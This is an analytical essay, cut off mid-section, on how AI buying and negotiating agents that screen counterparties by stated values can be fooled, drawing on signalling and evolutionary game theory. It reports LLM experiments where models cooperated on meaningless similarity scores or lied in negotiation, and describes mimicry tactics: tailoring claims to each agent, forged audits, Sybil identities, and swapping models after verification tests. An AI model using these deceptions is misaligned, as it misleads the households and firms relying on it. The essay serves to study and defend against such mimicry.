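# Strategic mimicry when AI agents screen counterparties by their stated values

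## Why stated values can be copied, and when a statement still informs

An AI agent that buys, hires or negotiates for someone can choose whom to deal with partly by what the other side says it cares about. Suppose an agent is buying eggs for a household that cares how hens live, and it cannot visit the farms. Two suppliers offer a dozen at the same price, and both promise on their product pages to put animal welfare first, but only one runs its barns that way and the other copied the promise.

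AI agents already make choices of this general kind, though mostly over price and terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Alibaba's Accio supplies sourcing agents that bargain over supplier prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls an agent that recommends or buys on a person's behalf a "proxy consumer".

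The *screening agent* is the AI agent that decides which counterparties to deal with, and a *counterparty* is any agent, firm or person that wants to deal with it. A counterparty's *stated values* are what it says it cares about or will not do, whether in a profile, policy, pledge or conversation. *Value fit* is how closely a counterparty's actual values match those the screening agent looks for. A *mimic* is a counterparty that signals matching values without having them.

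*Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work*, an online essay, makes a decent case for letting agents screen on values. It argues that few shoppers have the energy to study Indonesian labour practices before buying a shirt, so firms that treat animals or workers better go largely unrewarded. An agent could do that research for them. Firms could report whatever they think their customers care about, in any format, and agents would reward them according to how well they serve each user's values. A report on a chicken breast might cover the bird's hatchery, its illnesses and how it died, with video that an auditor could check. The essay concedes that at present little stops a competitor from making a similar claim without doing the work. Auditable video would deal with that problem, but free-form reporting alone would make it worse, because firms would be rewarded for what they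 write, whether or not it is true.

A commenter in an early forum discussion about earning the trust of AI systems also worried that once an AI system rewards signs of trustworthiness, people have a reason to forge them. They could pose as someone who kept a promise to the system, or pay for a good record and accept the expense.

There is some evidence that agents place more trust in counterparties that share their values. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) gave each agent in a pair a single value, such as hedonism or tradition, then had the two talk and rate each other. After a conversation in English about housing, trust ratings averaged 4.5 between agents with identical values and 2.1 between agents with the least similar values. In Japanese, the averages were closer, at 4.2 and 3.4. Each agent's value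 came from an instruction in its prompt. Anyone who runs a counterparty can write such an instruction after seeing which value the other side likes.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With no mention of similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. The experimenters then gave the models a score for how similar the other player was. Six never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini ignored the score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Similar decision-making differs from value fit, and cooperating with a near-copy of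 oneself can be good reasoning if the score is true. But a counterparty that can show a high score to a model that responds to these scores benefits even if the score is meaningless.

### What a claim does to the odds

Let p be the *base rate*, the share of matching types among all counterparties before the agent reads any signal. Suppose every matching type makes the welfare claim, and so does a fraction m of the others. Then p + (1 − p)m of all counterparties make the claim, and p of all counterparties make it truthfully. The chance that a claimant is a match is therefore

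**p / (p + (1 − p)m)**

This is Bayes' rule. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) includes it in the definition of equilibrium by requiring the receiver's beliefs after a signal to fit how senders of each type behave.

In the egg example, suppose that dealing with a match is worth +10 to the household, dealing with a mimic is worth −15, and refusing is worth 0. If the chance of a match is q, dealing is worth 10q − 15(1 − q) on average, which is at least zero when q is at least 0.6. If the base rate of matches is 0.5, an agent that ignored all claims and dealt with everyone would lose 2.5 per deal on average, so without more information it should refuse everyone.

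| Share of non-matching suppliers making the claim (m) | Chance that a claimant matches | Average value of dealing with a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +10 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | +1.7 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −2.5 |

So the claim is useful as long as no more than two thirds of the non-matching suppliers copy it. That limit is fairly high because matching suppliers are common in this example. When they are rarer, less copying is enough to make the claim useless. If only one supplier in five matches, the claim becomes useless when more than a sixth of the rest make it.

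The value of m is not fixed, because counterparties decide whether to make the claim based on how the agent responds to it. Suppose a mimic gains 8 when the agent accepts it and loses nothing by making the claim. If the agent accepts all claimants, every mimic makes the claim, m rises to 1, and the agent should go back to refusing everyone. Economists call this outcome *pooling*, where all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. In a *separating* outcome, different types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart.

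An outcome can also be stable when only some mimics copy the claim. Suppose copying costs a mimic 2 and making the claim costs a matching supplier nothing. If the agent accepts one claimant in four at random, a mimic that copies expects a quarter of 8, less 2, which is zero, so it is indifferent between copying and staying out. With that acceptance rate, it is stable for two thirds of the mimics to copy. The claim then carries information, since it raises the probability of a match from 0.5 to 0.6, but it is worth nothing to the household because the agent only breaks even at 0.6.

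The kind of message determines what keeps m down. *Cheap talk*, such as the sentence on the product page, requires the sender to give up nothing, binds no one, and offers the receiver nothing to check. A *costly signal* informs because a mimic must give up more to send it than a matching type must, relative to what each gains. A supplier that plans to keep its hens outdoors gives up little by signing a ten-year lease on pasture, but one that plans to keep them in cages would be paying for land it has no use for. *Verifiable evidence* is information that a sender can withhold but cannot falsify, because the receiver can check it, such as footage from a barn camera that the supplier cannot edit.

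Economists have mostly modelled cheap talk separately from evidence that senders can withhold but not fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, alongside the cheap-talk tradition that began in the same years. In Grossman and Milgrom's setting, even silence makes the receiver suspicious. But evidence can't prove everything. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least at a certain level but not that she can't play better. An egg supplier has the opposite problem, because it can easily show one good barn but will struggle to show that it has no bad ones.

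### Making the copy cost more than it earns

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic account of costly signals, using education as the example. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. Education level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting both money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least education level y* and 1 to everyone else.

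Each worker compares the extra wage, which is 1, with the cost of reaching education level y*. That cost is y* for the less productive, who don't get the education if y* is more than 1. It is y*/2 for the more productive, who do get it if y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly and confirms the employer's expectations. Education teaches nothing in this example and sorts people only because it costs the less productive more. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the cost of the signal falls as ability rises. Without it, everyone facing the same wages would invest alike.

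A signal lets the screening agent tell matching types from mimics only if it costs matching types less than they gain from sending it and costs mimics more than they gain. If acceptance is worth 8 to both types of egg supplier, a pasture lease that costs a matching supplier 4 and a mimic 10 separates them. If mimics can sublet the land and their cost falls to 6, they sign too. They also sign at the old cost of 10 if a bigger contract raises their gain to 12, so a signal that works for small orders can fail for large ones even if the signal itself hasn't changed.

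Separation can also leave honest parties worse off than they would be without signalling. With two groups of equal size and no signalling, Spence's employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the threshold at y* = 1.5, the more productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on the signal, which leaves them 1.25. Spence adds in a footnote that the cost of a signal may track one ability and not another, and the same holds for values. A supplier's lease on pasture is evidence about its hens but not about how it treats the people who pack the eggs.

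A free claim can also meet the condition if lying carries a risk. Sobel gives the example of a framed degree in a doctor's office. A patient can reasonably assume it is real because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties. The mimic in the earlier example gains 8 from acceptance. Suppose the screening agent catches it with probability d, and a caught mimic forfeits the 8 and loses a further L. Its expected gain from lying is then (1 − d) × 8 − d × L. With d = 0.4 and L = 15, that is 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so a rational mimic would not make the claim even though making it is free. At the same penalty, lying would become profitable if the detection rate fell below about 35%. If the agent caught only one mimic in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 72 to deter lying.

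That sum assumes that a mimic loses its gain when the agent catches it. If the mimic can keep the 8 even when caught, it expects 8 − 6 = +2, so it copies the stated values. The sum also assumes that someone can impose the penalty of 15. One way is a *warrant*, a deposit attached to the claim, which the counterparty forfeits if someone shows the claim to be false. Another is a *reputation system*, a record of past conduct or ratings that later partners can consult, where the penalty is lost future business.

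A reputation penalty works only on a counterparty that has to keep its identity. A mimic can use *Sybil identities*, multiple accounts that one party runs but presents as independent, to abandon a ruined reputation and start again, which brings L close to zero. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that AI agents lacked the identity and registration systems that people and firms take for granted, and warned that without robust record-keeping agents might erase or falsify their own histories. Spence relied on signalling costs for a related reason. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so the cost of the signal has to keep them honest instead. An agent that its owner creates for one transaction and then deletes has no more chance than a job seeker to build such a reputation, and perhaps less.

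Scale also favours the mimic. Suppose a convincing forgery, such as a fake audit report with a website for the fake auditor, costs 40 to produce, and each acceptance by a screening agent earns the mimic 8. The forgery loses money against a single agent and breaks even after five acceptances. If the mimic shows it to 100 agents, it costs 0.4 per target, against a possible gain of 8 from each. The cost therefore deters only a mimic with few targets. A signal stays informative at scale only if the mimic has to pay again for each agent it wants to fool, as when every buyer demands its own deposit or inspection.

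Mimicry may be a bigger problem among AI agents than among people, because human buyers differ in what convinces them. Kundu and colleagues note that interacting agents already commonly run on the same model family, since users tend to pick from the few most capable models. A false statement of values that convinces one of these agents will probably convince the others.

### When free talk is worth hearing

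Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one. It wants Sally in the demanding job if she is able and in the undemanding one if she is less able, and it initially considers the two equally likely. If Sally is able, her payoff is 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which would bore her. If she is less able, her payoff is 0 from the demanding job, which would wear her out, and 1 from the undemanding one. Rayco can therefore simply ask Sally about her ability, because lying would get her a job she doesn't want.

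Farrell and Rabin then change one number. The less able Sally now also gets 2 from the demanding job, because it pays better and performance is hard to monitor. Both Sallys want the firm to think they are able, and both say they are, so the statement carries no information. Rayco does best to give everyone the undemanding job, and the able Sally gets nothing even though she told the truth. The mimic in the egg market is in the same position as the less able Sally. It gains 8 from acceptance whatever it values, so what it says cannot distinguish it from other agents. Sobel states the general result that cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does if all types of sender rank the receiver's possible actions in the same order.

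The screening agent should therefore look for a counterparty that a mismatch would hurt, as happens in some collaborations. For example, a contractor who hates night work loses by claiming to love it if the claim gets them put on nights. A mismatch would not hurt a supplier that has nothing to lose from a disappointed customer.

Many situations lie between the two, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of them. Suppose a supplier's true welfare standard is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The supplier would like the screening agent to act as if the number were 0.12 higher, but no more than that, because a buyer that expects too much will impose terms the supplier cannot meet. The agent can't rely on exact claims. If it took them at face value, every supplier would add 0.12, and if it subtracted 0.12 to compensate,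 they would add 0.24.

Coarse statements can still be informative when suppliers have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the supplier can say only "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the agent responds by acting on the midpoint of the stated range, 0.13 or 0.63. A supplier at exactly 0.26 would like the agent to act on 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two statements. Suppliers below 0.26 prefer the low statement and those above it prefer the high one. Nobody gains by lying, because the only available exaggeration would move the agent's action too far. Statements can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. With a bias of 0.01, they can separate suppliers into seven grades, but with a bias of 0.25 or more they convey nothing about where a supplier falls.

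*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the sender in this game, with the true number, the bias and the payoff rule all in the prompt. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. They typically announced the true number plus the bias, so any receiver that knows the bias can work out the true number. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference, but giving them the number of grades in the equilibrium had a large effect. The reasoning models then named a correct grade in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did.

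*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied agents negotiating over a text channel and found results closer to the usual expectation. The agents with private information were systematically dishonest, and the uninformed agents were mildly credulous. The dishonest agents got no better deals by lying, since the uninformed agents mostly stuck to their prior estimates.

A screening agent would be wrong to rely on the candour seen in the first experiment. The reasoning models there could play strategically once given a hint, and whoever writes a counterparty's prompt can supply one. The theory of cheap talk is probably a poor guide to what a model will say without such hints, and a better one to what its owner will eventually get it to say.

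### One statement for every audience

A statement that anyone could make can also inform when the speaker has to make it to people who want different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a politician who always wants votes. The politician would claim to agree with liberals when alone with them, and with conservatives when alone with them, so neither group should believe the claim. In public, siding with one group loses votes from the other. Similarly, a firm would like its bondholders to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor. Farrell and Gibbons call the effect mutual discipline, because neither audience could trust the speaker in private, but the presence of each gives the speaker a reason to be honest with the other.

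Suppose some households in the egg market want animal welfare and others want the lowest price, and the price-minded households take talk of welfare as a sign of a markup. A supplier earns 8 from the audience it suits, but only 3 from deceiving the other audience, since misled customers soon leave. If it must make one public statement, a supplier built for low prices earns 8 by saying so and 3 by claiming to put welfare first, so it tells the truth. Its welfare-focused rival does too, for the same reason. The screening agents for both groups of households can therefore learn which supplier suits them from a statement that costs nothing to make.

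The arrangement works only if a supplier earns more from the right audience than from the wrong one, since otherwise it has no reason to prefer the truth. The audiences also need comparable weight. With 100 welfare-minded households and 20 price-minded ones, the low-price supplier earns 300 by lying and 160 by telling the truth. Screening agents that run on a few similar models and lean towards the same values would create this kind of imbalance.

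Private conversation removes that constraint entirely, because a supplier can state different values to each agent. The low-price supplier tells the welfare household's agent that hen welfare comes first, tells the other agent that price comes first, and collects 3 as well as 8. Every other supplier does the same, so each screening agent hears a perfect match from all of them and m goes to 1. The chance that a supplier claiming to match actually does then falls back to the base rate of 0.5. At that rate the agent should refuse them all, including any that told the truth.

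Human salespeople have always tailored their pitch, within the limits of their time and memory. An AI seller has hardly any such limits, and AI writing tools have made polished statements easy to produce. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) anticipates sellers' agents that tune product listings to how buyers' agents behave. In a conversation, the seller's agent can simply ask what the household cares about and then claim to care about the same things.

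A screening agent can partly counter mimicry by withholding its user's values until the counterparty has committed to an answer. It can also give weight only to statements that the counterparty published to all buyers before the conversation began. However, public statements can be less honest than private ones. Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases where a second audience prevents honesty that would have been possible in private. For example, the writer of a reference may be less frank if the candidate is going to read it. Similarly, a supplier with one bad barn might admit it to a single buyer who could help fix it, but would never put it on the product page.

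## Models of cooperators who recognise one another, and the mimics who follow

Some signs of a person's character, unlike their words, are involuntary. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush embarrasses a liar, but a person known to blush has an advantage in deals that depend on trust, because others can expect to notice if that person cheats them. In Frank's model, people's tastes evolve according to the payoffs they bring, and the resulting tastes differ greatly from the pure self-interest assumed in standard economic models.

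In a textbook version of the model, honest and dishonest people pair up for a one-off deal. Two honest partners earn 4 each, and two dishonest ones earn 2 each. In a mixed pair, the dishonest partner earns 6 and the honest one earns 0. The share of honest people in the population is h, and whichever type earns more becomes more common.

If nobody can tell the types apart and a share h of the population is honest, an honest person earns 4h on average and a dishonest one earns 6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h. The dishonest earn 2 more whatever h is, so they multiply until everyone is dishonest and earns 2. *Täuschung und Vertrauen*, a German text on trust, quotes Frank's statement of this result, that genuine cooperation cannot arise if cooperators and defectors look the same. If everyone could see the types for free, the honest would deal only with each other and earn 4, and the dishonest would earn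 2 and die out.

Now suppose that inspecting partners costs 1. An honest person who pays is sure to find an honest partner and nets 3. One who doesn't pay takes a partner at random and expects 4h. The two options are equal when h = 0.75.

| Share of honest people (h) | Honest, without inspection | Honest, with inspection | Dishonest, if the honest don't inspect | Dishonest, if the honest inspect |
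|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 5.6 | 2 |

When h is below 0.75, the honest do better by inspecting. They earn 3 while the dishonest earn 2 from each other, so h rises. When h is above 0.75, the honest do better by not inspecting. The dishonest then earn more than 5, and h falls. The population therefore hovers around three quarters honest. At that point the dishonest earn 5 when the honest don't inspect and 2 when they do, so they earn the same on average as the honest if inspection is skipped about a third of the time.

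So mimics persist because inspection is no longer worthwhile when mimics are rare. Collins (2012), reviewing Frank's 1988 book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes the same forces in words. Cheats thrive in a population of honest people because nobody has a reason to watch for them, while the few honest people in a population of cheats do well because they go to great lengths to find each other.

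Lowering the cost of inspection reduces the number of mimics but doesn't eliminate them. If inspection costs k, the equilibrium share of honest people is h = 1 − k/4. At a cost of 0.1, about 97.5% of people are honest. Above a cost of 2, honest people who inspect earn less, after paying that cost, than dishonest people earn from each other, so honest people die out. Frank likewise concludes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that a society has more defectors when character is more costly to detect. An AI agent can probably run many checks at very little cost, which would help. But if it stops checking once nearly every counterparty passes, mimics will have a reason to return.

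### When inspection makes mistakes

The textbook result depends heavily on the assumption that inspection never fails. Suppose instead that inspection misses a fraction e of the dishonest, and that everyone who passes pairs at random with others who pass. By Bayes' rule, the share of honest people among those who pass is q = h / (h + (1 − h)e). On average, an honest person who inspects earns 4q − 1, and a dishonest person earns 2 + 4eq.

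If inspection misses one dishonest person in ten, the population settles at about 71% honest, but only if it starts with more than a third honest. Below a third, honest people decline as a share of the population even when they inspect, because too many of the people who pass are mimics. If inspection misses one in five, their share falls at every mix where inspecting is worthwhile, and they die out.

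That calculation assumes that dishonest people pass by luck. If passing is a skill that others can copy, honest people do even worse. A dishonest person who always passes earns 2 + 4q, which is 3 more than an honest person who inspects, for any q. Among AI agents, a successful forgery may be a block of text that other counterparties can reuse as soon as they see it work.

How well people read each other's character is disputed. Frank, in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, asks readers to imagine losing an envelope of cash with their name and address on it. Most people say they can think of an unrelated friend who would certainly return it. They can't be relying on direct evidence, since they would never find out if the friend had kept such an envelope. Frank takes this as a sign that people believe they can know others well enough to judge character, but their confidence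 doesn't show that their judgements are right.

Binmore (2006), a long-standing opponent in this debate, says he is weary of the recurring idea that people reliably reveal their strategic dispositions through involuntary facial expressions. Collins also has doubts, because faking an emotion seems easy and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. If cheats fail mainly because people eventually find them out, reputation explains what Frank attributes to emotion.

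According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank argued in 1988 that evolution favours more scrutiny when meeting a cheat does more harm. The same reasoning predicts more manipulation when successful cheating brings larger gains. Larger deals could therefore improve both screening and mimicry, and the model alone doesn't show which would improve faster.

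### Marks that anyone can wear

Biologists have studied a simpler way for cooperators to find each other. In 1964 William Hamilton considered a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and also makes them help others with the mark. Richard Dawkins later illustrated the idea with a green beard, which gave it its name. The mark can be arbitrary, as long as one gene produces both the beard and the help, so that nobody has one without the other. If a gene produced only the beard, its carriers would receive the same help without giving any, and the gene would spread.

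Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* applies a similar idea to games and calls the mark a "secret handshake". It considers games with several stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others, and a population stuck in a worse one. A mutant then appears that can send a signal without lowering its payoff. It plays the better strategy against others that send the signal and the usual strategy against everyone else. The mutant does as well as the old population when playing against it, and better when it meets its own kind, so the worse outcome is no longer stable.

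The same mark lets cooperators invade a population of defectors in a prisoner's dilemma, at least for a while. With Frank's payoffs, unmarked defectors earn 2 each. Suppose a few marked newcomers arrive who cooperate with anyone who has the mark and defect against everyone else. The newcomers earn 2 against a resident and 4 against each other. If they make up 1% of the population, they average 2.02, and their lead grows as they spread, until everyone has the mark and earns 4.

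Then a mutant appears that has the mark but always defects. It earns 6 from each marked cooperator. If such mimics make up a share c of the population, the cooperators earn 4(1 − c) on average and the mimics earn 6(1 − c) + 2c. The mimics earn 2 more at every value of c, so they replace the cooperators. Everyone then earns 2 again, and everyone has the mark, so it no longer identifies cooperators.

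Mimics outearn marked cooperators at every stage of the invasion, so they can spread before the cooperators have won. Marked cooperators outearn unmarked defectors only if more than half of those with the mark are genuine cooperators. Early copying can therefore stop the invasion before it gets very far.

Robson's handshake is safer from mimics in the games it was designed for. Suppose that cheating a cooperator earned only 3 instead of 6, while mutual cooperation still earned 4. A defector with the mark would then earn less among marked cooperators than they earn with each other, so nobody would gain by copying the mark, even if copying it took no effort. The same condition made Sally's answer believable when the demanding job would have worn her out. But screening agents mostly need help in games where cheating a cooperator earns more than cooperating.

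### Simulated tags and tolerance

*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulated populations of 100 agents with no memory of past encounters. Each agent had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. It gave to a partner if the difference between their tags was no larger than its tolerance. Giving lowered the agent's score by 0.1 and raised the partner's by 1. Each agent had three chances to give per generation, with partners drawn at random. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance with occasional mutations. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents gave on 73.6% of occasions.

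That average includes repeated drops in giving caused by invasions of mimics. In a typical run, giving started at about 67% and fell to 43% by generation 70, because less tolerant agents received help from many and gave to few. Then a cluster of agents with nearly the same tag grew to 75–80% of the population, and its members mostly helped each other. Their tolerance drifted upwards. Eventually a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough to the cluster's to receive help, but whose tolerance was too low to give any back. Its offspring spread, and giving dropped sharply. But the offspring all inherited the same tag, so they gave to each other, and giving recovered once they became the new majority.

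*A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) solved a simplified version and traced these cycles to a surplus of random mutations towards tolerance. The rate of giving also depended on the set-up. It was 4.3% with two chances to give per generation, and 2.2% with three chances but a cost of 0.6.

In 2002 Roberts and Sherratt objected that the simulation excluded the most dangerous mimic. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so an agent always gave to a partner with exactly the same tag. When they allowed agents to refuse such partners, cooperation broke down, because an agent did better by refusing. In a cluster of identical tags, each agent gives three times and receives three times on average, so it nets 2.7. An agent that kept the tag but gave nothing would net 3.

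That objection seems decisive for stated values. The simulation showed that cooperation can survive among agents that *must* help those who match them perfectly. In a market, a counterparty can copy a statement word for word and still do as it likes, unless something other than the statement obliges it to help.

*Tag-Based Cooperation* (2012), a blog post, quotes a comment from the time by Sigmund and Nowak, who called the mechanism a form of kin selection, meaning help directed at relatives. The relationship can be genetic or, as with a dress code, cultural. In the simulation, agents inherited their tag and their tolerance from the same parent. Ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97% of its members had exactly the same tag. A shared tag was therefore a sign of common descent, which helps to explain why the tags worked. A tag that strangers can copy doesn't show common descent.

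In later models, marks can support cooperation even when mimics copy them. In 2006 Jansen and van Baalen described "beard chromodynamics", in which there are many beard colours and the genes for colour and for helping are only loosely linked. Mimics gradually make each colour unreliable. Meanwhile, helpers with a rare colour spread because few mimics have it yet, until mimics acquire that colour too. Cooperation survives in the population as a whole, provided that individuals interact mostly with their neighbours. File-sharing networks can go through a similar cycle, in which people who download without contributing get into a good network and the contributors leave to start another.

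Changing marks is worthwhile only if mimics take long enough to copy each new one. With Frank's payoffs, a mark that mimics haven't copied adds 2 per deal to each cooperator's payoff, because both sides earn 4 instead of 2. If adopting a new mark lowers each cooperator's payoff by 10, the mark has to go uncopied for more than five deals. AI agents could change marks quickly, but mimics could copy them quickly too. Cooperators would also have to share each new mark with one another and keep it from the mimics. In the models, cooperators inherit the mark, whereas a screening agent would already have to know which counterparties to tell.

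### Agents that can read each other's code

Marks fail because a mimic can display one and still defect. Suppose instead that each side can read the program that will make the other's decision. Moshe Tennenholtz named this idea *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's program has the same text as its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 4. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the switcher earns at most 2. Neither player can therefore gain by switching. Copying is harmless here because a perfect copy also cooperates.

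Exact matching is fragile, though. An extra space or a renamed variable makes both programs defect, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Two developers who independently had the same idea would almost certainly write it differently. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy of an agent built on a language model would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Two shopping agents whose owners wanted different groceries would fail that test because their prompts would differ.

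More flexible programs can cooperate with opponents written in different ways. One design cooperates if its own cooperation implies that the opponent will cooperate, and others look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. But each has to establish something about the opponent's behaviour, which is much harder when the opponent is a large neural network than when it is a few lines of code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors, gives further reasons why full transparency is hard to use. It is rare in practice, and it allows many equilibria, including some that are worse for the players than ordinary play. At least one of the models would also have to take in another model with as many parameters as itself.

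They instead give each agent a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. In their main example, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each player 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if its number is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

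If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and earn 3. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.75, hoping to defect more often, the distance becomes 0.25. Its agent then cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time, and the opponent's agent cooperates when the noise is at most 0.75, which happens three quarters of the time. A player gains 3 when the opponent's agent cooperates and another 1 when its own agent defects, so the player who lowered its threshold expects 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.75, which is 0.25 less than before.

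Smaller changes don't benefit a player either. If a player lowers its threshold by x, up to a half, its expected payoff is 3 − x. Unlike under exact matching, the penalty grows gradually with the difference, so two agents that differ slightly can still cooperate most of the time. A mimic can't make its agent more likely to defect without also making it look more different.

The paper also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation, in a more complex prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation gave each side −1 and full defection −5. When two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, all 26 runs ended at or very near mutual defection. When the networks were first pretrained to do well against both copies of themselves and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.77 across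 all 28. The pretrained networks lost some of their cooperation once they began adapting to each other.

### What the similarity score has to measure

The threshold example works because the score measures how the agents make the decision in question. Scores based on something else may not be informative. Kundu and colleagues found that two models recognised random scores as noise but still cooperated when the score was 100%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in about 25% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in about 67%.

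Models also overestimated their similarity to others when they judged it themselves. In another experiment, each model rated how similar other models were to itself, based on their answers to a set of personality questions, their explanations, or both. It then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the score. The models achieved 80% of the optimal joint outcome when scores were based on explanations alone, and 40% when they were based on answers alone. The extra cooperation benefited these models, but it also means that a mimic could do well by writing explanations that resemble the screening agent's own reasoning, whatever the mimic then decides.

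Whether a genuine score justifies cooperation depends partly on a dispute in decision theory. Suppose that if one agent switches its choice, the other makes the same switch with probability b. With Frank's payoffs, an agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 2b + 6(1 − b), or 6 − 4b. That is less than the 4 it would get from continued mutual cooperation when b is above one half. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory, because an agent's own choice is evidence about what a similar agent will do. Under causal decision theory, it is valid only if the first choice causes the second. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids the dispute by analysing which policies the agents' owners should submit, because an owner who submits a different policy changes the score the other agent sees.

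### Proving which model is running

To use any of these results, a screening agent would need proof that a particular program will make the counterparty's decision. The proof would have to cover the weights, the prompt and any surrounding software that could change the output. It would also have to show that the owner can't replace or overrule the program before the deal is complete. The screening agent would still need to predict how that program behaves, or reliably measure how closely the program resembles the agent's own.

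Remote attestation can supply part of this. A processor with a protected area computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The screening agent then compares the fingerprint with that of a known program. In principle the fingerprint can cover the model's weights and its prompt, and the method adds little overhead to running the model. But it depends on the key staying secret, and the counterparty may own the machine that holds it. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from Intel server processors using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with these keys could forge signed fingerprints.

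Cryptographic proofs don't require the screening agent to trust the counterparty's hardware. The operator commits to a set of weights and proves, without revealing them, that they produced a given output. But these proofs are slow to generate. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is much smaller than frontier models.

A less demanding method is to question the model repeatedly and compare its answers statistically with those of the model it is supposed to be. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Such tests can expose a careless substitution, but a mimic could run the expected model during the test and a different one afterwards.

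These methods concern only the software, but many deals depend on what happens outside it. If an agent controls a payment, its owner could use attestation to show that the agent will release the money on delivery. The egg supplier could prove every detail of its sales agent in the same way, but that would give the household no evidence about how the supplier keeps its hens.

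## Costly signs among commune members and taxi passengers

A commune shares its food, housing and income, so anyone who gets in can live off the others' work, which economists call free riding. Every applicant says they believe in communal life, and the commune can't easily tell who means it.

Many communes have imposed rules that look wasteful, such as celibacy, plain dress or a ban on dealing with outsiders. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that such rules can leave rational members better off. He modelled a religious group as a club whose members benefit more when the others take part more. A rule that makes life outside the club harder or more embarrassing deters people who want the club's benefits but plan to spend their energy elsewhere.

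Suppose a commune's shared goods are worth 10 a year to each member when everyone works and 5 when only half do. Working costs a member 3. If half the members are free riders, each member who works nets 5 − 3 = 2. The commune then bans trade with the nearby town. The ban costs a committed member 2, because they seldom go there. A free rider with a business in town would lose 12, more than the 10 the commune could ever offer, so free riders leave. Each member who remains nets 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, which is 3 more than before, even though the ban itself produces nothing.

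The ban works because it is harder on free riders than on committed members, just as the pasture lease was harder on the supplier with cages. If the ban lowered everyone's payoff by 2, the free riders would stay.

The same ban can also change how a person behaves without revealing anything about them. Suppose another member gets 4 from a day in town and 3 from a day's work on the commune's land. If the ban cuts the value of a day in town to 1, this member will work on the land as steadily as a believer, but would go back to town if the commune lifted the ban.

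### Requirements and survival in 83 communes

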